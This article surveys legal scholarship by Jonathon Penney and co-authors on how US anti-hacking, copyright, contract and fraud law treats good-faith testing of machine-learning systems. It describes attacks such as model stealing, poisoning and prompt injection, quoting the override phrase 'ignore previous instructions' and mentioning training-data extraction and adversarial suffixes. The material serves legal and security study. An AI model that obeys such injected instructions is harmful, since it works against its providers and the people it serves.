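# Jonathon Penney on legal protection for AI security and red-teaming research

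## Penney's claim and the laws it concerns

Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, and several co-authors argue that US anti-hacking law is so broad and unclear that it deters people from testing AI systems in good faith. Flaws these testers would have found stay in place, leaving the systems less secure.

These testers work in adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can break machine-learning systems, copy them or extract private data from them, and how to defend against such attacks. Many of them do red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with or without its owner's consent. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case. Two security researchers copied the machine-learning model behind Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, practised against the copy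 offline, and then wrote emails that got past the real filter. This was the first exploited flaw in a machine-learning system to enter the US National Vulnerability Database.

A criminal could have taken the same steps, and the researchers differ mostly in their purpose and in what they do with the findings. Such work is usually called good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm, though the term's exact limits are disputed. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), does little to distinguish this research from crime. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, call it alarming that the law does not separate the two more clearly.

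### The authors and the papers

Penney is an associate professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto and holds a York University research chair in artificial intelligence, data governance and the law. In an interview with Hendrix, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney also listed a long-standing fellowship at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group known for its research on spyware, and a post at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Most of Penney's research is about chilling effects, in which people give up lawful or valuable activity for fear of legal or other consequences. One early study compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance.

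Penney's co-author Ram Shankar Siva Kumar worked on the security of machine learning at Microsoft. Another co-author, Kendra Albert, taught at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, whose work includes advising security researchers. The third, Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School, is a well-known writer on computer security.

Penney joined a project already under way. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues had used scenarios from the technical literature to ask how computer-crime, copyright and tort law would treat four kinds of attack. Albert co-wrote that paper without Penney or Schneier.

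Two papers by Penney, Siva Kumar, Albert and Schneier followed in 2020. In February, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argued in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacks on machine learning can serve the public. Someone who suspects that a facial-recognition company trained its system on their photograph can check by membership inference, which uses queries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. A researcher who wants to know whether a lender's model weighs race may have few ways to find out other than attacking it. That summer, *Legal Risks* sorted eight kinds of attack by whether they would violate the CFAA and forecast how the Supreme Court would read the statute.

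Penney and Schneier wrote about the CFAA again in 2021, in an article on WhatsApp's lawsuit against the spyware company NSO Group. The next paper on AI, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024), was written without Schneier and took up prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model act against its designer's instructions. The proposed remedy also changed. The hope in 2020 was that courts would read the statute narrowly. In 2024 Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar supported safe harbors, meaning rules or promises that conduct meeting stated conditions will not bring legal action, and asked for amendments to the statute. The first remedy fell short for reasons that depend on the CFAA's wording.

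### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 as a fairly narrow law against breaking into computers, and Congress and the courts have since widened it. Two of its prohibitions are relevant to AI security and red-teaming research.

A person violates Section 1030(a)(2)(C) by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". Courts apply "protected computer" to practically any machine with an internet connection, so the term hardly limits the provision. They also read "information" broadly. Albert and colleagues note that looking at data without copying it probably counts as obtaining it.

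Section 1030(a)(5) concerns damage. Its subsection (A) covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. It makes no difference whether that person has an account on the system. Prosecutors have used the provision against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops responding, and courts have applied it to bulk email that swamped a company's network. Subsections (B) and (C) cover people who had no permission to access the machine at all: (B) requires that they cause damage recklessly, while (C) requires only that damage and loss result. (The 2024 paper paraphrases (C) as "damage or loss", which would make it wider than the statute's own wording.)

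The CFAA defines damage as "any impairment" to "the integrity or availability" of a system, a program, data or information. This definition omits confidentiality, the third property that security specialists usually aim to protect. An attack that extracts secrets from a model without impairing it is therefore hard to bring under section 1030(a)(5), and Albert and colleagues report that courts have consistently held that disclosure alone is not damage. The same attack may still fall under section 1030(a)(2)(C).

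Both provisions are criminal, but section 1030(g) also lets private parties sue over violations, usually only if they have suffered a loss of at least $5,000. Civil suits may be the more pressing danger for AI testers, because the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. That policy does not bind companies, and the department can withdraw it.

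### The broad and the narrow reading

Someone who breaks into a system from outside has clearly acted without authorization. But most people who test commercial AI have an account, and the provider has agreed to let them send queries. Their risk under section 1030(a)(2)(C) depends on the meaning of "exceeds authorized access", which the federal appeals courts disagreed about before 2021. Each appeals court's reading of federal law binds the trial courts in its region until the Supreme Court rules, so the same conduct could be a crime in one state and lawful in another.

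In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues counted a four-to-three split among the circuits over when users exceed their access. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Massachusetts, Texas and Illinois, held that users do so when they obtain information for an improper purpose, which usually meant in breach of an agreement, policy or terms of service. For example, a departing employee might download company files in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, held that users exceed their access only if they are not allowed to obtain the information for any purpose. In practice, this meant that the user had to get around a technical barrier to reach it. The remaining circuits had not decided.

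A subscriber to an image-recognition service might send a long series of ordinary queries and use the answers to rebuild the model, even though the service's terms forbid reverse engineering. Because the subscriber bypassed no access barrier, a court in San Francisco would probably have found no violation of section 1030(a)(2)(C), but a court in Boston might have found a federal crime.

The 2020 authors favored the narrow reading and expected the Supreme Court to adopt it. They drew partly on the Ninth Circuit, which had reasoned that Congress wrote the CFAA against hacking and that the broad reading would make criminals of "millions of unsuspecting individuals" who break a website's terms. They also argued that the narrow reading was better for security, because a company that cannot rely on its terms of service has more reason to build technical defenses. Those terms may well stop researchers,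 who read them, but criminals ignore them. A company that suffers real harm can still sue under state law for breach of contract or for interference with its business.

The point about who reads the terms is the strongest of these, since it does not depend on how companies would react. The prediction about technical defenses is plausible, but the authors offer no evidence that companies had been relying on legal threats instead of engineering. The prediction is also in some tension with *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which the same four people had written a few months earlier. That paper warned that hardening a system against membership inference can shut out a researcher who wants to hold its owner to account, so on that view tougher defenses are not always a gain.

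The remedy also had a more basic limit, because a narrow reading of "exceeds authorized access" does not affect section 1030(a)(5), under which the authors thought several of their eight attacks could bring liability anywhere in the country. Researchers would also still have to worry about state contract law if companies can use it against them. The Supreme Court rejected the improper-purpose reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Three years later, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar still concluded that there was a reasonable, though not certain, case that prompt injection violates the CFAA even when the tester acts in good faith, so they turned to safe harbors and legislation.

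### Copyright locks and terms of service

Penney's papers on AI testing analyze the CFAA, but Park and Albert list eight areas of US law that can create legal risks for security researchers. Two of these areas recur in the debate about AI.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures, such as encryption and password checks, that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It also forbids trafficking in tools for bypassing them, which can be a problem for researchers who want to share their code. The government reviews exemptions every three years. One exemption covers security research, but a request for one covering AI testing failed in 2024.

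Others made most of the argument about Section 1201 and AI, and Penney's connection with it is slight. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, a report on a conference talk that grew out of the 2020 work, the speakers suggested that the ban on circumvention could conceivably apply to attempts to reverse engineer a model. The report lists Penney among the presenters, but the slides, *Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits* (2021), name only Siva Kumar and Albert.

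Terms of service are the contract that a provider sets for its users. Breaking them is ordinarily a civil matter, so the provider can sue for money or for an order to stop, but the user does not face criminal penalties. The broad reading of the CFAA was alarming because it turned a private company's list of prohibitions into something close to criminal law. That reading is gone, but the contract remains, and the provider writes it. According to SC Media, the speakers thought that a well-drafted agreement could cover any kind of attack on a machine-learning system, including those that the CFAA misses.

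### Penney's theory of chilling effects

This matters to AI security only if legal risk changes what researchers do. Penney's theory about when it does supports the claim about the CFAA less than one might expect.

The usual account of chilling effects in American law goes back to a 1978 article by the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. It holds that people keep quiet to avoid punishment when they know a law exists but are unsure how far it reaches. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, considers this account too narrow and poorly supported by research on how people behave. Penney instead proposes a social conformity theory, in which a chilled person follows what they take to be the norm in an uncertain situation.

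The psychology behind it dates back to the 1930s, when Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an optical illusion, so there was no right answer. People who judged alone gave widely differing distances. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their answers converged, and they kept to the group's answer when they later judged alone. Penney connects this with experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, who found that people rely more on social norms as the law becomes more ambiguous. Since obeying the law is itself a strong norm, someone who is unsure whether an act is legal will tend to avoid it, even if they believe it is probably legal.

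So far this supports the CFAA papers, because few statutes are as ambiguous as the CFAA. But Penney adds that an ordinary statute, addressed to everybody, produces chilling effects less often than other threats do, and that these effects are among the weakest. The effect grows as the threat becomes more personal, so a researcher who has received a letter from a company's lawyers should be much more deterred than one who has only heard that the law is unclear. The 2020 paper mostly discusses the second kind of researcher. The 2024 paper cites both Penney's theory and a long public record of companies threatening people who report flaws, which is the kind of evidence the theory requires.

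If people take their cue from those around them, the law's chilling effect should depend on who those people are, though the CFAA papers do not draw this conclusion. A university researcher may answer to lawyers who, as Park and Albert observe, often prefer to avoid risk even where a practice is common and probably legal. A hobbyist among people who break chatbots' safeguards for fun and post the results may feel very little chill. The same statute could then deter careful testers more than careless ones.

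Penney has since extended the theory in a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), which names AI among the tools that governments, companies and extremists use to control people. In the July 2026 interview with Hendrix, Penney described four factors that strengthen a chill: being watched, being uncertain, being singled out, and facing somebody with power or authority. A large AI company that threatens one researcher under an unclear statute would combine at least three of them, although Penney did not use that example. In the interview, Penney's remarks on AI were about machine-made disinformation and the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms. Penney wants to break up the largest technology companies and build on anti-SLAPP laws, which help defendants get rid of lawsuits brought to silence critics.

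## The 2020 analysis of eight attacks on a machine-learning service

A tester's legal risk under the CFAA depends on what the tester does. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues examined this question in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), two years before Penney and the co-authors did. The group, lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Washington, applied the statute to five invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars misread them. In another, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes a grocery store's facial-recognition cameras mistake her for someone else. In a third, teenagers send a credit-scoring model thousands of pictures of skateboarders labeled as risk-averse, and one of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.

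Calo and colleagues could argue such cases either way. The founder arguably transmitted "information" that causes harm, but did not get past any security measure. The teenagers planted a false association in the model, but only by using the system as its designers invited people to. In the nearest precedent, a player had found that a certain sequence of buttons made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. A federal court in Nevada refused to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security. Calo and colleagues worried that a court that ruled against the founder would struggle to excuse a traveler who wore the makeup past airport cameras, and that researchers could not tell what the law allowed. They asked for an exemption for research into the resilience of AI.

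In *Legal Risks*, Siva Kumar and colleagues set out to fill two gaps. Calo and colleagues had covered only three classes of attack, and earlier work had not addressed the appeals courts' disagreement over what it means to exceed authorized access.

### The test case and the verdicts

The 2020 authors assume a paid image-recognition service. A customer submits an image and gets back a label. The attacker is an ordinary paying customer who cannot see the training data, the algorithm or the features that the model relies on, and so can only send queries and study the answers. The customer has agreed to terms that the authors modeled on Google's terms for its programming interfaces. These contain five prohibitions:

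1. reverse engineering the software or trying to extract its source code;
2. interfering with or disrupting the service;
3. scraping content, building databases from it or keeping permanent copies;
4. copying or modifying content, or making derivative works from it;
5. misrepresenting the source or ownership of content.

In an evasion attack, the customer alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when researchers added noise to abnormal X-rays and a system classed them as normal. Model inversion uses the model's answers to recover sensitive facts from the training data, such as patients' genetic markers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in that data. Model stealing builds a working copy of the model from queries and answers. Reprogramming gets the model to do a job its owner never intended. Researchers made an image classifier count squares, and a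 spammer might make one solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Poisoning corrupts what the model learns, often through a feedback channel. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and trolls got it to post racist messages within 24 hours of its release. A supply-chain attack tampers with a model before the victim installs it, for example during the download. An attacker can also exploit a conventional flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in the software the model runs on.

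The authors gave each attack three verdicts, two for the access provision and one for the damage provision.

| Attack | Section 1030(a)(2)(C), narrow reading | Section 1030(a)(2)(C), broad reading | Section 1030(a)(5)(A), damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
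| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the narrow reading, only tampering with the supply chain and exploiting software flaws violate the access provision, because only those attacks break through a technical barrier. Both are conventional hacking, and the machine learning is almost incidental. Albert told SC Media that the newer kinds of attack are "much more like playing Go Fish" than like hacking a computer, since the attacker asks questions and infers information from the replies.

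Under the broad reading, the outcome depends on how the provider drafted its terms. Evasion is marked "No" in that column only because the Google-style list does not forbid it. If the provider added a clause against misleading inputs, the same query could become a federal offense in Massachusetts but remain lawful in California.

The table's one-word verdicts are imprecise. For supply-chain attacks, the table has "Possible" under the damage provision, while the text calls a violation "probable" and then a prima facie violation, meaning that the elements of the offense appear to be present unless the defendant can rebut them. The reasoning about software dependencies is almost the same, but the table has "Yes". Under the broad reading, the verdicts for reprogramming and poisoning both rest on the clause against interfering with the service, yet one is "Yes" and the other "Possible". For a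 researcher who wants legal advice, the reasoning is a better guide than the verdicts, and it depends mostly on how the attacker carries out the attack.

### Copying a model for three dollars

The analysis of model stealing is the most careful of the eight. The attacker sends images that cover every category the service recognizes, records each answer, and trains a new model on these image-answer pairs. Training one model on another's answers is now usually called distillation. Researchers had used queries to copy models hosted by Microsoft, Google, IBM, Face++ and Clarifai. The copies were more than 80% accurate and cost less than $3 to make.

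This is lawful under the narrow reading because the attacker does not bypass any barrier. The damage provision does not apply either, since the original model still works as before.

The broad reading is harder to apply, and Siva Kumar and colleagues see arguments on both sides. A court might well doubt that a company's terms can make it a crime to draw inferences from answers the company supplied. But the terms forbid reverse engineering, which fairly describes what the attacker is doing, and a court could also regard the copy as a derivative work. The authors settle on "possible". That seems right, though the clause fits imperfectly because it refers to extracting "source code", and a model trained on another model's answers may contain none of the original's code.

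A company that relied on copyright would face the same difficulty. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 paper that copyright protects how code is written, not what it does, so a rebuilt model that behaves like the original probably does not infringe. Trade secret law might help, but only if the owner had taken reasonable precautions against disclosure. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer publishes a copy of the model, the provider may have no contract claim against anyone who downloads it.

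### When a trick counts as damage

The table is weakest in its treatment of reprogramming. Siva Kumar and colleagues hold that evasion causes no damage because it does not destroy, corrupt or delete files and leaves the data on the system as complete and usable as before. They then hold, without explaining the difference, that reprogramming does cause damage because the special queries impair the system's "integrity" or "availability".

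Neither evasion nor reprogramming alters the model. A classifier that has counted squares for one customer will label the next customer's photographs exactly as it did before. If damage requires a lasting change to files or data, neither attack causes it. If a system loses its integrity whenever it does something its owner did not intend, both attacks count as damage, evasion more clearly than reprogramming. In one of the paper's examples of evasion, researchers added harmless code from an online gaming repository to ransomware, and Cylance, a commercial antivirus product, classified the ransomware as safe. That defeats the product's purpose, whereas counting squares only puts a classifier to an odd use.

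Nothing suggests that the attacker's queries in the test case slow the service for anybody else, so it is hard to treat the reprogramming as a loss of availability. The service does use computing power on the attacker's task, but the attacker is a paying customer. An attacker who sent enough queries to slow the service for others would be mounting a denial-of-service attack, which the provision covers anyway.

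Siva Kumar and Albert, who both co-wrote the 2020 analysis, had taken a different view of evasion in their 2018 paper with other colleagues. There they considered an attacker who alters the image of a check so that a bank's software reads a higher amount. They suggested that prosecutors could treat the altered image as transmitted code and the bank's lost money as the damage. That argument is doubtful, because the CFAA defines damage as impairment of data or systems and treats financial loss separately. The 2020 conclusion on evasion is an improvement, but the analysis should have made the same correction for reprogramming.

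Poisoning has a stronger case for counting as damage, because it changes the model. But the table's unqualified "Yes" goes further than earlier work. The 2018 paper called liability plausible but raised the question of when harmless inputs become malicious if a system, like Tay, is meant to learn from whatever people tell it. Calo and colleagues had the same doubt about the teenagers and their skateboarders.

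The inconsistency matters beyond the count of squares. Someone who uses a prompt to make a chatbot ignore its instructions also makes a model do what its owner did not intend, without altering the model. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar had to return to the meaning of damage when they wrote about prompt injection in 2024.

### Three arguments for a narrow reading

Siva Kumar and colleagues defended the narrow reading on policy grounds, arguing that it would lead to better technical defenses, that terms of service deter researchers more than criminals, and that companies could still bring contract claims. They called expansive terms "a legalistic form of security theater" and saw no need to stretch an anti-hacking statute to protect firms from competitors.

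The 2018 paper gives a little support to the argument about technical defenses. After researchers showed in 2016 that they could copy models through a prediction service, one of the affected companies replied that intellectual property law would still discourage people from doing so, however easy it was. So at least one company answered a technical weakness with a legal threat, possibly one with little basis in law. This doesn't show that the company would have built a technical defense if it had known the threat was weak.

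The 2020 paper gives little evidence for its claim about deterrence. It cites a textbook, a newspaper article, a paper from an advocacy group and *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case about academic research that would breach websites' terms. The court found that the planned research would not be a crime under the CFAA. Such lawsuits show that some academics took the risk seriously, but not how many others did or what research they gave up. Nobody has surveyed criminals about terms of service either, though the terms seem unlikely to deter many of them.

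### Evidence on whether researchers hold back

The best data on researchers predate the 2020 paper. In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues reported two studies, one of companies and one of researchers, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They wanted to answer software companies that had called the chilling effect anecdotal.

For the first study, two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software to ask permission to test a product. Three other researchers had agreed to take part but then withdrew, two because they feared retaliation from companies. Of the 75 companies, 36 replied and 15 gave permission, usually with conditions. Most of the 15 wanted advance notice of the findings, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then excluded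 companies that might not have received the request and those that had insisted on a phone call. Among the rest, academics had obtained permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Independent researchers could therefore seldom remove the legal risk by asking permission first.

The second study was an online survey. The team invited 1,369 people from mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, and 110 gave usable answers. To avoid leading respondents, the survey listed legal risk as one of five possible reasons for not studying a product, alongside others such as lack of time or computing power.

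| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Decided against studying a target because of legal concerns (agreed or strongly agreed) | 38% |
| Had ever feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Had dropped or changed a project out of that fear | 53% of those who had feared it |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been sued or otherwise named as a defendant | 2 people |

One respondent reported destroying their notes, and another reported keeping a vulnerability undisclosed for ten years. The survey is also a rough test of Penney's view that a threat aimed at a particular person chills more than a law that applies to everybody. Half of those who had received a threat strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from a target, compared with nearly a quarter of all respondents. That fits Penney's view, but only about 24 people had been threatened, and some of them reacted defiantly.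 One wrote that the threat was meant to silence them and that they "obviously did the exact opposite".

These figures can't be applied directly to researchers in general. Only 8% of those invited ended up in the sample, and people with a legal grievance may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, anyone who had left the field entirely was unlikely to be on the mailing lists. Responses were also somewhat inconsistent, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. The survey questions covered legal challenges in general, so the results support the claim that law deters researchers but don't show that terms of service do.

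In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) found that half of the respondents to a pilot survey had received at least one legal threat. This is higher than the earlier figure of 22%, but it does not establish a trend because they surveyed journalists as well as security researchers.

The fullest recent account is Park and Thomas (2026), *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, which draws on interviews with 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experience of legal risk. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents spanning more than thirty years. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight lawyers and other professionals who support such researchers. According to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, the interviews totalled 54 hours and took place between November 2024 and January 2026.

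Researchers described abandoning projects, withdrawing talks and avoiding whole subjects. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, an article about the study, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) find it especially alarming that some researchers keep the flaws they discover secret because they fear the consequences of disclosure. This secrecy makes the researchers targets for theft, bribery and coercion. One said a stranger had offered enough money to move an entire family to a better neighborhood in exchange for the flaws and the researcher's silence. The researcher reported turning the offer down after some thought. If such offers are at all common, fear of a law against hacking may help supply the market for hacking tools.

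The interviews cannot show what share of researchers legal risk deters, because Park and Thomas sought out people who had run into it and left out those who never considered it. Pisaniello and colleagues themselves warn that the data are not suited to quantitative comparison and that the trends they report rest largely on participants' impressions. Some participants had continued despite the risk. The interviews also don't show how serious the undiscovered flaws were, or whether researchers who gave up one project did equally useful work on another.

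### Why contract law complicates the remedy

Participants named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk. The CFAA came second, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Pisaniello and colleagues explain that essential research often risks breaching the terms of the system under study, and that some terms restrict both testing and reporting results.

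This finding is good evidence that researchers pay attention to terms of service, as the 2020 paper said. The paper also said that real adversaries do not stop because the terms forbid something, and one participant said almost the same thing. But the finding also shows a conflict between two of the paper's arguments. The paper objected to terms of service because they frighten off useful researchers, then reassured companies that they could still enforce the same terms through contract claims. A narrow reading of the CFAA removes the threat of prosecution for breaking the terms but leaves the risk that researchers mention most.

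The result can be read more favorably. The interviews took place after *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 policy change, so contract may have been mentioned most often partly because researchers had become less afraid of the CFAA. In that case, the remedy of 2020 partly worked. The interviews cannot settle this, because they also covered many older projects and included people in Britain. The number of mentions also does not measure severity. A researcher may worry about contracts every week and about prison only once, yet still consider prison the stronger reason to drop a project.

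A contract claim can deter researchers even if it would fail in court. Pisaniello and colleagues report that legal threats were costly and disruptive even when they had little basis and nobody followed them up. One letter from the researcher's own lawyer sometimes made the company drop the matter, but that helps only researchers who have a lawyer. University lawyers were less dependable, and several participants had learned that they work for the university.

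Fraud was well down the list, but it is another risk that a narrower CFAA would not remove. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, encountered this problem while planning to test commercial age-verification systems. They wanted participants to wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. Working with a legal clinic, they designed the study to avoid unauthorized access, which dealt with the CFAA. The study would still have involved giving false information to a company's system, and anti-fraud law turned out to be the harder problem. Xiao and colleagues count misleading prompts to language models among the kinds of deception that can raise the same question. Federal wire fraud is a crime, so researchers who think they now face only civil suits may be mistaken.

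## The 2024 analysis of prompt injection under anti-hacking law

The Supreme Court settled much of the appeals courts' disagreement in June 2021, when it decided *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. Van Buren had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors won a conviction for exceeding authorized access.

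As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, the appeal depended on the meaning of the word "so". Under the CFAA, people exceed their access if they use it to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Van Buren took it to mean only "by using a computer", so that anyone allowed to get the information that way was within the law. Six justices agreed with Van Buren. Under their "gates-up-or-down" test, a user either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area inside it. A user with access to Folder Y but not Folder X violates the CFAA by taking information from X, but not by taking it from Y for a bad reason. The three dissenters compared Van Buren to a person who trespasses by entering land for a purpose other than the permitted one.

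Penney and his 2020 co-authors had predicted the result correctly. Most of the "Possible" verdicts they gave under the broad reading lost their basis, because a ban on reverse engineering restricts how customers use answers they are allowed to have. But the Court relied mainly on grammar, not on their arguments about better security.

The Court also did not go as far as the 2020 paper's version of the narrow reading, which required a technical barrier. In footnote 8 it declined to say whether a contract or policy could close a gate. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, welcomed the ruling as good for security researchers but found the footnote confusing, since the ruling seemed to address exactly that question. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an employee who plays solitaire against a rule that work computers are for business does not violate the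 CFAA. If the rule instead forbids opening the games folder, the employee might, although much of the opinion suggests otherwise.

A chatbot's provider could draft its terms the same way. A clause such as "users may not access the system's hidden instructions or training data" restricts which information users may access rather than their purpose in accessing it, so footnote 8 may allow it to count as a gate. The footnote may also preserve earlier rulings that a company can sometimes end a user's permission with a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who continues after such a letter is therefore in a weaker position than one who has only broken the terms.

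### One prompt and two readings

Albert and colleagues applied the gates test to prompt injection. In the kind of system they describe, a filter screens the user's prompt for forbidden requests. The application then adds a system prompt, a set of plain-English instructions that the provider keeps hidden. The model writes an answer, and another filter checks it. In a direct injection, the user types the attack. The classic example is "ignore previous instructions" followed by a request. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model later reads on someone else's behalf.

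Their conclusions depend on the method, the effect and whether the attacker already had permission to use the system:

| Injection | Access provision, section 1030(a)(2)(C) | Damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, retrieves information, no permission to use the system | Almost certain liability | Unlikely |
| Direct, retrieves information, permitted user | Plausible but unsettled | Unlikely |
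| Direct, harms or repurposes the system, permitted user | Plausible but unsettled, if the user also obtains information | Depends on the harm |
| Indirect, retrieves information | Less likely | No |
| Indirect, harms or repurposes the system | Uncertain | Depends on the harm and on intent |

The hardest case, and the most common for testers, is a permitted user who retrieves information. Suppose a subscriber types a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private training data, as one attack did by asking the model to repeat the word "poem" forever. The subscriber is allowed to use the input box, so whether retrieving the data exceeds authorized access depends on whether the model behind the box is a separate "area".

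Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that the user has to enter the closed area. On that reading, the subscriber is safe because they never left the input box. Albert and colleagues compare the subscriber to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Hackers call this social engineering, and it has rarely created a risk under the CFAA since *Van Buren*.

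Elsewhere the Court described the violation as obtaining information in areas that are "off limits". This wording does not obviously require entry. If obtaining the information is enough, the subscriber may be liable. A court would then have to decide what puts information off limits: a password, a safety filter or perhaps only a clause in the terms of service.

For training data, the entry reading seems better. Even the "off limits" passage refers to information located in a particular area, but the data a model has memorized is spread through its numerical parameters rather than stored in a separate folder. The model uses those same parameters to answer unrelated questions, such as one about cooking, so if they counted as a closed area, every subscriber would enter it with every query.

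The system prompt is a better candidate for a separate area because it is a distinct text that the provider withholds, although the model processes it together with the user's words. The clearest candidate would be a company's customer records. If a prompt makes a chatbot fetch another customer's file, the file comes from an ordinary database with its own permissions, much like Folder X. Albert and colleagues ask whether the system prompt and the model are separate areas but do not say which is the better candidate.

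A recent Ninth Circuit ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, gives the entry reading some support. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and received instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, found Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The opinion quotes *Van Buren* to show that access means "entering" a system or part of one. It also invokes the rule of lenity, under which courts, even in civil suits, resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability.

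Both points would give the subscriber only limited help. The panel was deciding, at a preliminary stage, who had entered Amazon's system, and it confined its ruling to the facts before it. A chatbot subscriber clearly enters the provider's system, and the dispute is about how much of that system the subscription covers.

### Whether a single database widens liability

Albert and colleagues suggest that the question of areas may not arise if a language model is merely a more powerful database, because there may then be no separate areas inside it, only the database and its data. They say this would increase the scope of liability.

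For permitted users, the opposite seems more likely. If the system has only one area and the subscriber may enter it, the gate is up for all of it. Van Buren had access to the license-plate database, so his reason for searching it did not matter. Likewise, on the single-database theory, a subscriber who extracts training data has misused a database they were already allowed to access.

The claim could be right if the subscription covered the input box but not the database behind it. A visitor to a shop's website may search for shoes but has no general right to the shop's records. But that argument again divides the system into two areas, the box and the database, and the theory was supposed to remove that division. The theory could also simplify a case against someone with no permission at all, but that person would already be liable. Albert and colleagues do not explain which argument they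 had in mind, and their claim does not follow without some such argument.

### What a filter is meant to do

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, reached a firmer conclusion. He argues that code enforces a chatbot's content restrictions, so someone who deliberately gets around them has passed a closed gate. He mainly compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a system to make it reveal or change restricted data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal, and Kilovaty sees a strong case for treating prompt injection the same way.

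He also answers two likely objections. In his view, text that the model generates still counts as information obtained from a computer, even though nobody had stored it there, and the prompt itself can be evidence of intent. For example, researchers got a model to write a post encouraging drunk driving by adding a specially designed string of letters and symbols to the request, which is hard to do by accident.

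Kilovaty acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and it is hard to say which one a chatbot's filter is. Kilovaty suggests that the law may need to give more weight to the user's state of mind and to what the model produces. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) describes the offense as access in excess of authorization, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI that its developers did not open to users. Kilovaty would reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful injections.

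The SQL analogy works best when a prompt extracts confidential records. It works much less well when a prompt produces malicious code or deepfake pornography, because the filter then limits what the model will make, not which stored information a user may see. Kilovaty most wants to reach these cases, so the prosecutions he favors would rest on the weakest part of his argument.

Penney's earlier work offers a way to separate the two kinds of filter. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the spyware company NSO Group under the CFAA, alleging that it had compromised many WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. Many experts criticized the suit, but Penney and Schneier (2022), in *Platforms, Encryption, and the CFAA*, defended it on a theory they call network trespass. Part of their approach is to ask what a code-based barrier is intended to do before deciding whether bypassing it should bring liability.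 Encryption, for example, is meant to keep outsiders away from messages. According to Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Kerr similarly objects that SQL injection runs contrary to a system's intended function.

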